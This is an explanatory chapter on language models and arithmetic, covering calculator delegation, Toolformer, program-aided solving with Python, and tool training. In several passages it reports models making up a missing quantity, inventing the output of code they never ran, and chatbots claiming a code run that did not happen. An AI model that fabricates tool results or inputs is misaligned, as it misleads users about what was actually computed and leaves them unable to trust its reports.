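Unlike a calculator, written working needs no outside program and also helps with problems other than arithmetic. For a long multiplication, though, it is slow, uses a lot of computation, and may still give the wrong answer.

### Calculation errors, but not invented quantities

The limit on steps and the partial methods inside models explain calculation errors well. They fit the steep loss of accuracy on longer numbers, the missed carries, and the wrong products whose first and last digits are correct. For GPT-3 the evidence is indirect, since it comes from similar models and from GPT-3's own answers, but no finding so far contradicts the explanation.

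Invented quantities need a different explanation, because every mechanism in these studies transforms operands in the prompt into an answer. A question about the price of a kettle contains no operands, so neither more layers nor a perfect method of addition would supply the price.

Written working has the same limitation. It can help when the model has learned the necessary facts separately, such as the coordinates of Chicago and Tokyo, and has to combine them. If a fact is missing, the model may make it up in the first line and calculate correctly from there. If asked what three kettles cost, it could write that one costs $29.99 and that three therefore cost $89.97. The multiplication is right, but the working makes the total look better supported than it is.

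## Experiments with calculator modules and routers

Writing out the steps makes long calculations more accurate, but the model still generates every digit and can get any of them wrong. *Delegation* avoids this by passing the calculation to an external program, such as a calculator, and using the result it returns.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a dozen kettles cost at $29.99 each. The system first has to recognise that the question calls for a calculation, then choose the calculator over its other modules, such as a search engine or a currency converter. Next it has to turn the question into the expression 12 × 29.99, interpreting "a dozen" as 12 and "each" as a sign to multiply. The calculator returns 359.88, and the system puts this number into its reply.

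Turning the question into an operation and operands is called *argument extraction*. A calculator cannot check this step. If it received 10 × 29.99, it would correctly return 299.90, even though the question called for a different calculation. A language model or another trained network usually does every step in this example except the multiplication, so errors can still enter at any of those steps.

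### Calculator annotations at OpenAI

OpenAI tried an early form of delegating calculation in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. People wrote the solutions in ordinary English, and software then added annotations to many of the calculations. For example, in a solution that shares 96 cookies among 16 people, the annotation "96/16=6" appears inside double angle brackets and is followed by "6 cookies".

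Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on these solutions, treating the annotations like any other text. They used the calculator only when a trained model solved new problems. Once the model had written the opening brackets, an expression and an equals sign, a program evaluated the expression and wrote the result in place of the model's next tokens. The model then continued from the correct number. If the evaluation failed or took too long, the model generated the number itself.

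All the models in the study had the calculator, so the results do not show how much it helped. Even with it, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved only 20.6% of the test problems. When the researchers trained the model to give just the final answer, it solved 5.2%. This drop reflects the loss of both the written working and the calculator, which the model could use only while writing out steps.

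One sample problem shows two of the remaining errors. Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, and 100 books cost $500, so he can buy 1,800 books for each school. The 6-billion-parameter model sent 27,000 / 500 to the calculator, which correctly returned 54, the number of hundred-book lots. The model then used 54 as the number of books and divided it by three to get 18. The full-sized GPT-3 began with the same division, but right after the calculator's 54.0 it wrote "5400$ per book", both miscopying the result and misinterpreting it as a price.

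### AI21's router and the Jurassic-X experiments

In 2022, AI21 Labs proposed a more general design called MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. A trained network called a *router* sends each question to one of several modules, which may be language models or ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no module fits, the question goes to a general-purpose language model. One module's output can become another's input.

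AI21 built a MRKL system called Jurassic-X. Karpas and colleagues focus on argument extraction when describing it, because a calculator needs exact numbers and symbols, while people describe the same sum in many ways. For example, "I lost one ball", "I dropped one ball" and "One ball was taken from me" all describe subtracting one without naming the operation.

The experiments used simpler questions, generated from templates, such as "How much is 58 plus 12?" They used a 7-billion-parameter version of AI21's model Jurassic-1 and prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a few artificial tokens, in this case ten, placed before the question. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from a wrong operation or operand in the model's call to it.

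| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit additions | Additions of one to nine digits | 100% at every length |
| One-digit multiplications | Multiplications of one to nine digits | 98% at six digits, 100% at the others |
| Numbers in digits | Numbers in words | 15.6% |
| Numbers in words | Numbers in digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers in words | Numbers in words | 98.8% |
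| Addition only | Division | 47.7% |
| Single operations | Multiplication, then addition | 99.6% |
| Single operations | Addition, then multiplication | 1% |

For the addition experiment, Karpas and colleagues trained Jurassic-X on only 40 pairs of one-digit numbers. It got every longer sum right, whereas GPT-3 got only 9.3% of five-digit sums right when it did the adding itself. Jurassic-X only had to copy the two numbers into the calculator call, and copying nine-digit numbers is much easier than adding them. The test had 50 problems for each length above one digit, so a perfect score at one length is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. But a perfect score on all 400 of these problems makes an overall error rate of even 1% unlikely.

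The system scored low on number words because its training questions did not cover them. "Twenty seven plus thirteen" requires the same call as "27 plus 13", so the arithmetic is no harder, but training on questions with digits taught the system only to copy numbers, not to turn words into digits. Accuracy on number words rose to 98.8% once the training questions used them. With a calculator, training coverage limits which wordings the system can turn into the correct sum, whereas without one it limits which sums a model gets right.

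This skill transferred better from number words to digits than the other way around. After training on numbers written as words, the system handled digits almost perfectly, probably because it had learned to write the numbers as digits in either case. Karpas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in how the model represents the two forms.

They also tried replacing prompt tuning with few-shot prompts containing ten examples from the training set. This worked perfectly at every length when the numbers were written in digits. When they were written in words, accuracy fell from 100% for two-digit numbers to 62% for four digits, 17% for seven and zero for nine. This looks very much like GPT-3's decline on longer sums, even though the calculator did all the adding. The number 123,456,789 takes fourteen words to write out, and the model evidently could not learn to convert phrases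 that long reliably from a few examples.

Different phrasings caused less trouble, though the results varied. After training only on "How much is *x* over *y*?", the system answered other division questions perfectly but got 72.7% right on the unfinished statement "The ratio of *x* and *y* is". The standard deviation across training runs was 46.5 points, so at least one run must have scored very low.

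The system did worst on questions such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" After training on single operations, it got only 1% of them right. The correct call is 2 + 4 × 8, which gives 34, while a call with misplaced brackets, (2 + 4) × 8, would give 48. One likely reason for the low score is that "the sum of 2 and" had always been followed by a plain number in training. This can't fully explain it, because the system got 78.4% of similarly worded questions right when they used division instead of multiplication. In a separate experiment, where the training included other two-operation questions, accuracy on the addition-then-multiplication questions averaged 40.6%.

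These experiments do not test the router's main function, choosing between modules, which Karpas and colleagues left for a separate discussion. Every test question was an arithmetic problem, so the results do not show how often Jurassic-X would recognise one in a real conversation, or call the calculator when it should not.

### Toolformer: learning where to insert a call

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), mainly at Meta, studied when a model should use a tool. They trained GPT-J to insert calls to five tools into its own text. One was a calculator that could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and rounded results to two decimal places. The others included a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search.

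The training examples came from ordinary web pages. GPT-J saw a few demonstrations of calculator calls and then proposed places to add more. A program ran each proposed call, and the researchers kept it only if the result helped GPT-J predict the text that followed. They measured this with a weighted loss,

*L* = −Σ *w*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that GPT-J gives to the *k*th token after the call. The weight *w*ₖ falls from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth, and later tokens do not count. A lower loss means a better prediction.

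Let *L*⁺ be the loss when GPT-J has both the call and its result. Let *L*⁻ be the loss without any call, or with a call but no result, whichever is lower. Schick and colleagues kept the call if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold chosen for each tool. Suppose a result raises the probability of the next token from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else. The loss then falls by (ln 0.6 − ln 0.1)/3, or about 0.6, so the call passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.

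One page compared temperatures of 735 and 499 kelvin and then gave the first as 1.47 times the second. The call 735 / 499 returned 1.47, which made the next words much easier to predict, and the call scored 1.59. Another page gave the number of patients who had reached hospital alive as 85 (23%). GPT-J generated a call dividing 85 by 23, which has no useful meaning. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the rest of the sentence, so the call scored −0.02 without any person or program having to judge whether the division made sense.

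After this training, the model wrote text as usual until it reached the point in a call where a result should follow. A program then ran the call and inserted the result, and the model continued.

More than a million documents yielded only 3,680 useful calculator calls after filtering at a threshold of 0.5, and only 138 at a threshold of 2. Web pages evidently don't often contain a simple calculation whose result appears in the next few words.

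Schick and colleagues tested the model on three sets of short arithmetic word problems, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Correct answers | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Toolformer with calls switched off | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

The two Toolformer rows use the same trained model, so the difference between them, 23 to 29 percentage points, is the best measure of what the calls contributed. With the calls, GPT-J also scored far above the much larger GPT-3.

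Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of these problems but still got more than half of them wrong, so most of its errors can't have come from failing to use the tool. Wrong expressions probably caused many of them. The system also allowed only one call per problem and could not use one tool's result as another's input, so it couldn't look up a kettle's price and then multiply it by three.

The 97.9% figure also depends on a setting that started a call whenever the marker for one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the marker had to be the most likely token, Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. Schick and colleagues also found that small changes in wording often affected whether the model made a call. In similar experiments with GPT-2, versions with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from the tools,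 apart from Wikipedia search.

More direct training in argument extraction also helped. In *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning*, Dutta, Pandey and colleagues trained GPT-J to translate word problems into formal steps for a separate program to calculate. They rewarded it for choosing the right operations and number of variables, as well as for the right answer. Its accuracy on SVAMP was about 31 points higher than that of GPT-J prompted with solved examples. Toolformer's gain over plain GPT-J was 24 points, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer on ordinary web text, while Dutta and colleagues used thousands of word problems.

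### Copying digits into the call

A model can pass the wrong digit to a program even when the operation is obvious. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), Qian, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 three small programs for column addition. One split the numbers into digits, one added the digits in a column, and one attached each new digit to the answer. For 11 + 25, GPT-3 wrote a call to add 1 and 5, the program returned 6 with nothing to carry, and GPT-3 then wrote the call for the tens.

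The prompt contained four solved examples, and the test went up to 30 digits. GPT-3 did much better on long sums with the programs than without them, but its accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. The programs did each addition exactly, but GPT-3 had to find the right digits for each call and sometimes copied the wrong ones.

A simpler test supports this explanation. GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but when every digit was the same, it failed beyond about 30 digits. A model can find its place in a random number by matching the last few digits it wrote, but in a row of identical digits, those digits match at every position.

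Qian and colleagues then removed the need for the model to copy digits. GPT-3 wrote only actions, such as moving a cursor one place to the left or adding the current column, and a program read the digits at the cursor. With 15 examples of up to five digits, the system got every sum right at all the lengths they tested. Jurassic-X had reduced copying errors by copying each number once and leaving the whole sum to the calculator, which gave it far fewer chances to copy a digit wrongly than a system that makes a separate call for every column.

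### Exact arithmetic inside a small model

In a more recent design, the model still does the arithmetic, but a program controls what it reads. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that accepts images, to do sums on a digital sheet. The program lays out the numbers in columns and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The model returns the digit to write, the new carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves on, without calculating any digit of the result itself.

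Because the model reads nothing else, only a limited number of pictures can occur. For addition, each of the two digits can be 0 to 9 or blank, and there may or may not be a carry, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 pictures. A thousand-digit sum uses the same 242 pictures as a ten-digit one. If the model answers all of them correctly and the program moves through the columns correctly, every sum of any length must be right. Addition, multiplication, division and the other operations have 2,446 pictures in total. The model got 12 of them right before training and all of them right afterward.

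Written working can't have this kind of guarantee, because each new step may depend on everything the model has written so far. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can then rule out an error on a longer problem.

Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in a test with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. The best of ten other models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 217. But Sketchpad is slow for a calculator. On a laptop, a sum or difference of up to 20 digits typically took two seconds, and a division to ten decimal places took seven.

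It also has the same difficulty with words as Jurassic-X. A version trained for conversation called the sheet in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, but wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. On GSM8K problems that the researcher had not used during development, it scored 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original model. The training had made the model worse at multi-step reasoning, and exact arithmetic did not make up for the loss.

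*The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with a very different design. The researchers linked two copies of a small model through their internal activations, so that one could use a calculator while the other wrote the answer. In the best of 890 configurations, accuracy on plain arithmetic rose from 36.2% to 96.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 39.1%. The researchers suggest that the signals between the two copies disrupted reasoning that the original model already did well.

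### Should models delegate arithmetic at all?

Karpas and colleagues argue that language models should hand some tasks to exact methods. They do not claim to know in general which tasks these are, but they include arithmetic. Their design also lets developers add a module without changing the others, since only the router needs new training. The call to the calculator shows which calculation the system ran, whereas a model's own explanation of a sum may be made up.

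Wolfram writes that machine learning may work well 95% of the time while the other 5% remains out of reach. This is often good enough for an essay, which has no single right answer, but not for a distance or an integral. A calculator can add any two numbers with one method. Developers could instead correct ChatGPT's mistakes one at a time, but Wolfram thinks they would need to fix an almost infinite number of them to match even a tiny part of what Wolfram|Alpha does.

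Wolfram's design also gives the job of argument extraction to Wolfram|Alpha, which would translate ChatGPT's ordinary English question into exact code. The language model then doesn't have to write a formal expression, but Wolfram|Alpha can misread a question too. Wolfram still sells this approach, and in February 2026 he announced a version for any language model in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (Wolfram, 2026). Experiments elsewhere also support leaving the arithmetic to a calculator. At OpenAI, Cobbe and colleagues found minor bugs in their calculator, but fixing them improved results by only about 1%, so most of the remaining errors came from the model.

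Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix addition, but they object to treating this as a route to reliable general-purpose systems. Arithmetic is unusual because its errors are easy to detect and a perfect program for it already exists. Models have other weaknesses that are hard to define or that nobody has noticed yet, and developers cannot build a module for a failure they don't know about. If a model that can help with advanced mathematics still fails at column addition, a calculator corrects the sum but doesn't show what else the model might get wrong. In Bie and colleagues' tests, even the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code got some sums wrong, either because it did not run any code or because it miscopied the result.

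The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The case for delegating calculation is very strong for someone who needs a correct total, and Bie and colleagues offer no reason to avoid it. Still, AI21's own results support their wider point. The calculator fixed long sums at once, but numbers written as words needed separate training, and even extra training did not fully fix questions that combined two operations.

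Newer models weaken the claim that individual fixes are the only alternative to a new kind of model. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The two tests are not directly comparable, because these models had up to 32,768 tokens for each reply, whereas Bie and colleagues had asked for just the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums still looked just like its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted them without a calculator.

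## Experiments with generated Python

A calculator evaluates one expression at a time and accepts only the kinds of expression its designers chose in advance. In late 2022, two research groups tried a more general approach, in which the model wrote a whole program in Python, a popular programming language, and software called an interpreter ran it.

### One problem, three ways

Suppose a factory has 4,386,572 screws and receives 57 crates with 68,943 screws in each. How many screws does it have now?

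A model that answers directly has to do both the multiplication and the addition before it writes the first digit of 8,316,323.

A model that writes out its working might first calculate that 57 × 68,943 is 3,929,751, then add 4,386,572 to get 8,316,323. But if it got one digit of the product wrong and wrote 3,919,751, its final answer would be wrong too, at 8,306,323, even if it did the addition correctly.

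With code execution, the model writes something like this:

```
screws_at_start = 4386572
crates = 57
screws_per_crate = 68943
screws_received = crates * screws_per_crate
answer = screws_at_start + screws_received
```

Each name on the left is a variable, which stores a quantity for later lines to use. The interpreter does the multiplication and the addition, and the model never writes the product or the total. In OpenAI's calculator experiment, GPT-3 received 54.0 from the calculator and then wrote 5400. That mistake can't happen in this program, because the interpreter passes the product directly from the fourth line to the fifth. The model still has to copy three numbers from the question and choose the right operations.

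Python can also sort lists, handle dates and repeat a step a million times, so developers don't need a separate module or call format for each kind of problem. Its whole-number arithmetic is exact however long the numbers are. It normally rounds decimals to about 16 significant digits, which rarely matters in a word problem.

### PAL

In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this method on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code and ordinary text. Each prompt contained a few solved problems, with a Python program as the solution and no final answer. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the program ends by subtracting the money she spent from the money she started with. Codex then wrote a program for a new problem, and the Python interpreter ran it once to produce the answer.

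Eight of the 13 tasks were sets of school word problems. Three others involved coloured objects, a table of penguins, and dates. The last two were counting the items of one type in a list and repeating words according to instructions. Codex did better with Python than with written working on all 13, sometimes by a wide margin. It counted items correctly 96.7% of the time with Python and 73.0% with written working.

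On GSM8K, the set of school word problems from OpenAI's calculator experiment, Codex scored 72.0% with Python and 65.6% with written working. PaLM-540B, a Google model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, had scored 56.9% with written working. The paper's abstract reports the 15-point lead over PaLM-540B, but more than half of that lead came from the choice of model, and Python added the other 6.4 points.

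The gap narrowed further when Gao and colleagues ran Codex 40 times on each problem and took the most common answer. Python then scored 80.4%, compared with 78.0% for written working. Voting removes many random errors but takes forty times the computation.

### The same problems with larger numbers

GSM8K tests arithmetic only lightly, because about half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

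| Codex | GSM8K | GSM-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written working | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

With the larger numbers, the score fell by 42.5 points for written working and by only 10.8 for Python. The most likely reason is that Codex could no longer do the arithmetic, since most questions still needed the same steps as before. In one problem it had to take 5% off a price of $3,921,772.0722. It correctly tried to find 95% of the price, but wrote $3,730,654.0682 instead of about $3,725,683.47. When the researchers compared 25 pairs of solutions to the easy and hard versions, the working was nearly identical in 16. Putting larger numbers in the solved examples raised the score for written working only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

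The way the researchers built GSM-hard could have favoured Python. They needed new correct answers for more than 1,300 questions, so for most of them they took a program that Codex had written for the original question, put in the larger number, and ran it. If that program had reached the original answer by luck, its wrong answer to the new question became the official one, and Codex could later be marked correct for repeating it. The researchers checked 25 of the programs and found no mistakes. That result is compatible with an error rate as high as one in nine, but even that rate would explain only a small part of the 38-point gap between Python and written working.

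Some of the new questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow.

### Taking the interpreter away

Python might instead have helped because writing a program led Codex to a clearer plan. To test this, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then predict its output without running it. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above its score for direct answers.

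Together with the GSM-hard result, this is strong evidence that the gain came from running the code. GSM-hard makes the arithmetic harder while keeping the plan mostly the same, and the score held up only when an interpreter did the arithmetic. When the second experiment kept the program but removed the interpreter, almost all of the advantage over direct answers disappeared. If a clearer plan had been the main benefit, Codex should have kept much of its score without the interpreter.

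The second experiment exaggerates the value of exact arithmetic. Codex also had no interpreter when it wrote out its working, yet it scored 65.6%. Written working includes intermediate results, whereas a line of code such as "money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost" contains an instruction but not the number 15, so in the second experiment Codex had to do the whole calculation before writing the first digit of the answer. The interpreter therefore replaced both the arithmetic and the record of intermediate results. Comparing the interpreter with written working gives a better estimate of the value of exact arithmetic, about 6 points with small numbers and 38 with large ones.

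The score still depended on how well Codex planned the solution. In a separate test, replacing the descriptive variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for written working. The names make no difference to the interpreter, so Codex must have written worse programs. Squeezing each solution into a single expression lowered the score to 47.8%. A program with one named quantity per line apparently helps the model in some of the same ways as written working.

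The model also has to be able to write code. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with written working and 8.6% with Python. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 46.9% with written working and 65.8% with Python.

### Program of Thoughts

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported almost the same method at about the same time, also mainly with Codex. They gave the programs access to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one example, someone saves $20,000 for three years, and compound interest would yield $1,000 more than simple interest. The interest rate *x* satisfies

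20,000(1 + *x*)³ − 20,000(1 + 3*x*) = 1,000.

Codex got this problem wrong when it wrote out its working. When it used Python, it wrote a program that built the equation from named quantities and passed it to SymPy, which can solve it to give a rate of about 12.6%. An ordinary calculator could not have solved the equation, because the unknown appears in two different forms on the left side.

A program also helps when a calculation repeats the same step many times. A model that got each addition right 90% of the time would almost never get all 50 right in a series of 50, whereas a program can do them in a short loop.

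The researchers used five sets of word problems and three sets of questions about company finances. They gave Codex four to eight solved examples for each set.

| Codex | Written working | Python | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1% | 71.6% | 8.5 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 45.3% | 54.1% | 8.8 |
| SVAMP | 76.4% | 85.2% | 8.8 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 65.2% | 73.2% | 8.0 |
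| FinQA (finance) | 40.4% | 64.5% | 24.1 |
| ConvFinQA (finance) | 45.6% | 64.6% | 19.0 |
| TATQA (finance) | 61.4% | 69.0% | 7.6 |

They compared the two methods on the fifth word-problem set, MultiArith, only without solved examples. Python scored 92.2% and written working 79.3%, but the second figure came from an earlier study of GPT-3, so the two scores may come from different models.

The largest gains were on two of the financial sets. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the size of the numbers, since company accounts often contain figures in the millions. Although they accepted answers from written working on FinQA if they were within 0.1% of the right one, Python still scored 24 points higher. This fits the result on GSM-hard, where their own version of the method scored 61.8%, almost the same as PAL. Exact arithmetic did not prevent other mistakes, most often taking a wrong figure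 from the accounts.

The researchers also tried correcting the written working with a calculator. This raised the GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, because the correction followed fixed rules and missed many calculations. On AQuA, Python helped most with equations, repeated steps and counting combinations. It made little difference to plain arithmetic problems, which Codex could solve about as well in writing.

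Codex is long out of date, and its scores are now only of historical interest. The paper's later results for GPT-4 show how the benefit of Python changed with a newer model. On SVAMP, GPT-4 scored 97.0% with written working, which left little room for improvement, and 97.4% with Python. The gain was larger on GSM8K, from 92.0% to 97.2%, and largest on FinQA, from 58.2% to 74.0%.

### What an interpreter adds in theory

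Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that models will still need an interpreter even if their arithmetic keeps improving. They offer two proofs.

One proof uses a function whose output is completely unpredictable. If the output is a string of *m* zeros and ones, a model without access to the function can only guess it, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 digits. A model that can call the function gets the right string every time. The proof is correct but has little bearing on Python, because a patient person, or a model with enough written working, could carry out a Python program's instructions by hand and get the result without guessing.

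The other proof is about how long that would take. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number from 1 to *N*. A loop that does this takes a few dozen tokens and hardly gets longer as *N* grows. In written working, the model has to write out each check. At 20 tokens a check, ten million numbers would need 200 million tokens, while Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 in their tests. For any token limit, some *N* is too large for written working but not for a short program.

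The limit on space is a much better reason to expect Python to remain useful, because even a model that never makes a mistake in arithmetic would still run out of space. A long enough search also takes the interpreter too much time, but computers can do ten million simple checks in seconds. The proof shows only that a suitable program exists, and the model still has to come up with it.

Lin and Xu then trained the model Qwen3-8B to use Python and tested it on 512 very hard competition problems. It solved 51.3% on a single attempt, against 35.9% for the original model without Python. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 82.0% at least once, against 68.4%. Even on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to a standard algorithm, the trained model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 256 attempts. It sometimes used Python to test an idea on a few simple cases before trying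 to prove it.

The version with Python had extra training that the original did not, so these figures reflect both changes. The researchers also trained a text-only version, which would have made a fairer comparison, but did not use it for these results.

### When Python makes a model worse

PAL needed only a few examples in the prompt. More recent models have already been trained extensively on long written working, and simply giving them Python can lower their scores. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five sets of competition problems. The model averaged 65.0% without Python and 62.6% with it. That difference is well within the margin of error, but Python clearly didn't produce a large gain.

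*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% without Python and 58.0% when it could use Python. It almost never ran any code, so faulty programs cannot explain the drop. The changed prompt probably disrupted the model's usual way of working.

When the model did use Python, it sometimes did so too late. In one problem it had to count patterns, counting rotations and reflections of a pattern as the same. Its written working led to 2420/32, or 75.625, but a count must be a whole number. It then wrote a program based on the same wrong assumptions. The program used whole-number division, which dropped the fraction, so the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

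Hwang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model makes a mistake in its written working and then copies the wrong value into a program as a fixed number. The interpreter calculates correctly from that value, and nothing reveals the error. This was unlikely in PAL, because Codex wrote almost no working outside the program.

### Training models to use Python

Both groups improved matters by training the models first on solutions by a stronger model that used Python, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes its more successful attempts more likely.

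In the usual version, an attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight in training is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are for all the attempts at that problem. If two out of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Python does not appear in this formula. Training makes the model use it more only if attempts with Python succeed more often.

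Cheng and colleagues chose problems that are very hard to solve without running code, rather than giving extra reward for running it. Lin and Xu tried a bonus for running code early, and training broke down. When all the attempts at a problem are right, each earns the same reward of 1, which cancels out in the formula that weights the attempts. Only the differences in the bonus remain, so about half of the right attempts get a negative weight just because they used Python later than the others.

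They solved this by calculating *A* from correct answers alone and adding a small, capped bonus afterwards. The model then ran its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Its accuracy did not measurably change, so using Python more often is not enough to make a model more accurate.

Cheng and colleagues made the fairest comparison, testing their trained model, TRICE-30B, with and without Python. AIME and HMMT are American school competitions, and the last two sets contain olympiad-level problems.

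| TRICE-30B | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% |

The gain of 8 to 17 points seems to be real, and not a result of the training making the model dependent on Python and so lowering the scores in the middle column. On four of the five sets, the model did slightly or clearly better without Python than it had before the training, and on APEX it scored zero both times. Most of the gain probably did not come from avoiding arithmetic mistakes. The researchers had another model classify the programs by purpose, and more of them explored small cases or searched through possibilities than did exact calculations.

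Dependence on Python did appear in an earlier experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. After the model was trained only on solutions that used Python, its score on BeyondAIME without an interpreter fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs, made up their output, and continued from there, much as Codex had to do when Gao's group ran it without an interpreter. Adding solutions without code to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

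Hwang and colleagues tried to prevent slips in written working by removing almost all of it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write a short plan and then only programs, each of which could use earlier programs' results. The first stage of training lowered its average score to 48.1%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 78.1%, and 99.2% of its final answers came from the interpreter's output. The best comparison is ASTER-4B, which had the same starting point and similar training but alternates between text and code. It averaged 73.8%, so the new format may have helped, though the margins of error overlap.

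### Where Python still helps

Python can now add little on ordinary school word problems, because leading models solve more than 95% of GSM8K without it. Large numbers are also no longer the obstacle they were for Codex, since the best models can multiply 20-digit numbers by writing out the steps.

In 2025, OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, a school competition, when it could use Python. OpenAI warned against comparing this with scores achieved without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. Many AIME questions ask for a number that a short program can find by trying every possibility.

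Python can still make a large difference when there is a lot of data. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026) tested whether models could analyse measurements from physics experiments, given as 100-by-100 tables of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when they could write code or work through the task in steps with tools than when they had to answer directly. Qwen3 hardly improved, so the benefit again depended on the model.

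The newest models still score higher on advanced mathematics when they have tools, although few of the tests isolate the effect of Python. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models on constructing mathematical objects with given properties. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 all got higher overall scores with code and web access than without, but the researchers enabled both together. The test materials were also online when Claude Opus 5.5 took the test.

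*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Research mathematicians contributed its 100 questions and were told not to make computation the core of the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so Python may not account for the whole gain. Without code, the model often used up its token allowance on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. Answering all 16 correctly would have raised its score to 84, still below the 90 it reached with code.

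When Stump and colleagues first let models run code on such questions, in the spring of 2026, the models tried brute force and often ran out of time. They generally did better without code, so the researchers left it switched off for the first round of the test. By September, the newer models were much better at judging when a program was worth writing.

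## Code execution in products: when it is used, skipped or invented

Experiments such as PAL automatically ran every program the model wrote. A chatbot first has to identify when a question needs code, and it writes the reply itself after the code runs. It can therefore give a wrong number because it ran no code or because it miscopied the output. It can also report a run that never happened, with a made-up result.

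### The Wolfram plugin

ChatGPT's users first got exact calculation through plugins, outside services that the chatbot could call. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4, and Wolfram's was among the first.

Wolfram repeated some of the questions that ChatGPT had got wrong in January, this time with ChatGPT connected to Wolfram|Alpha. It gave the right distance from Chicago to Tokyo, the right integral, and correct livestock figures. The livestock answer improved because Wolfram|Alpha holds livestock data, so a Python interpreter would not have helped with it.

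Through the Wolfram plugin, ChatGPT could either send Wolfram|Alpha a question in ordinary English or write a program in Wolfram Language. Wolfram|Alpha accepts loosely worded questions, but Wolfram Language code has to be exactly right. If the program produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again. A box labelled "Used Wolfram" showed what ChatGPT had sent and what the plugin had returned.

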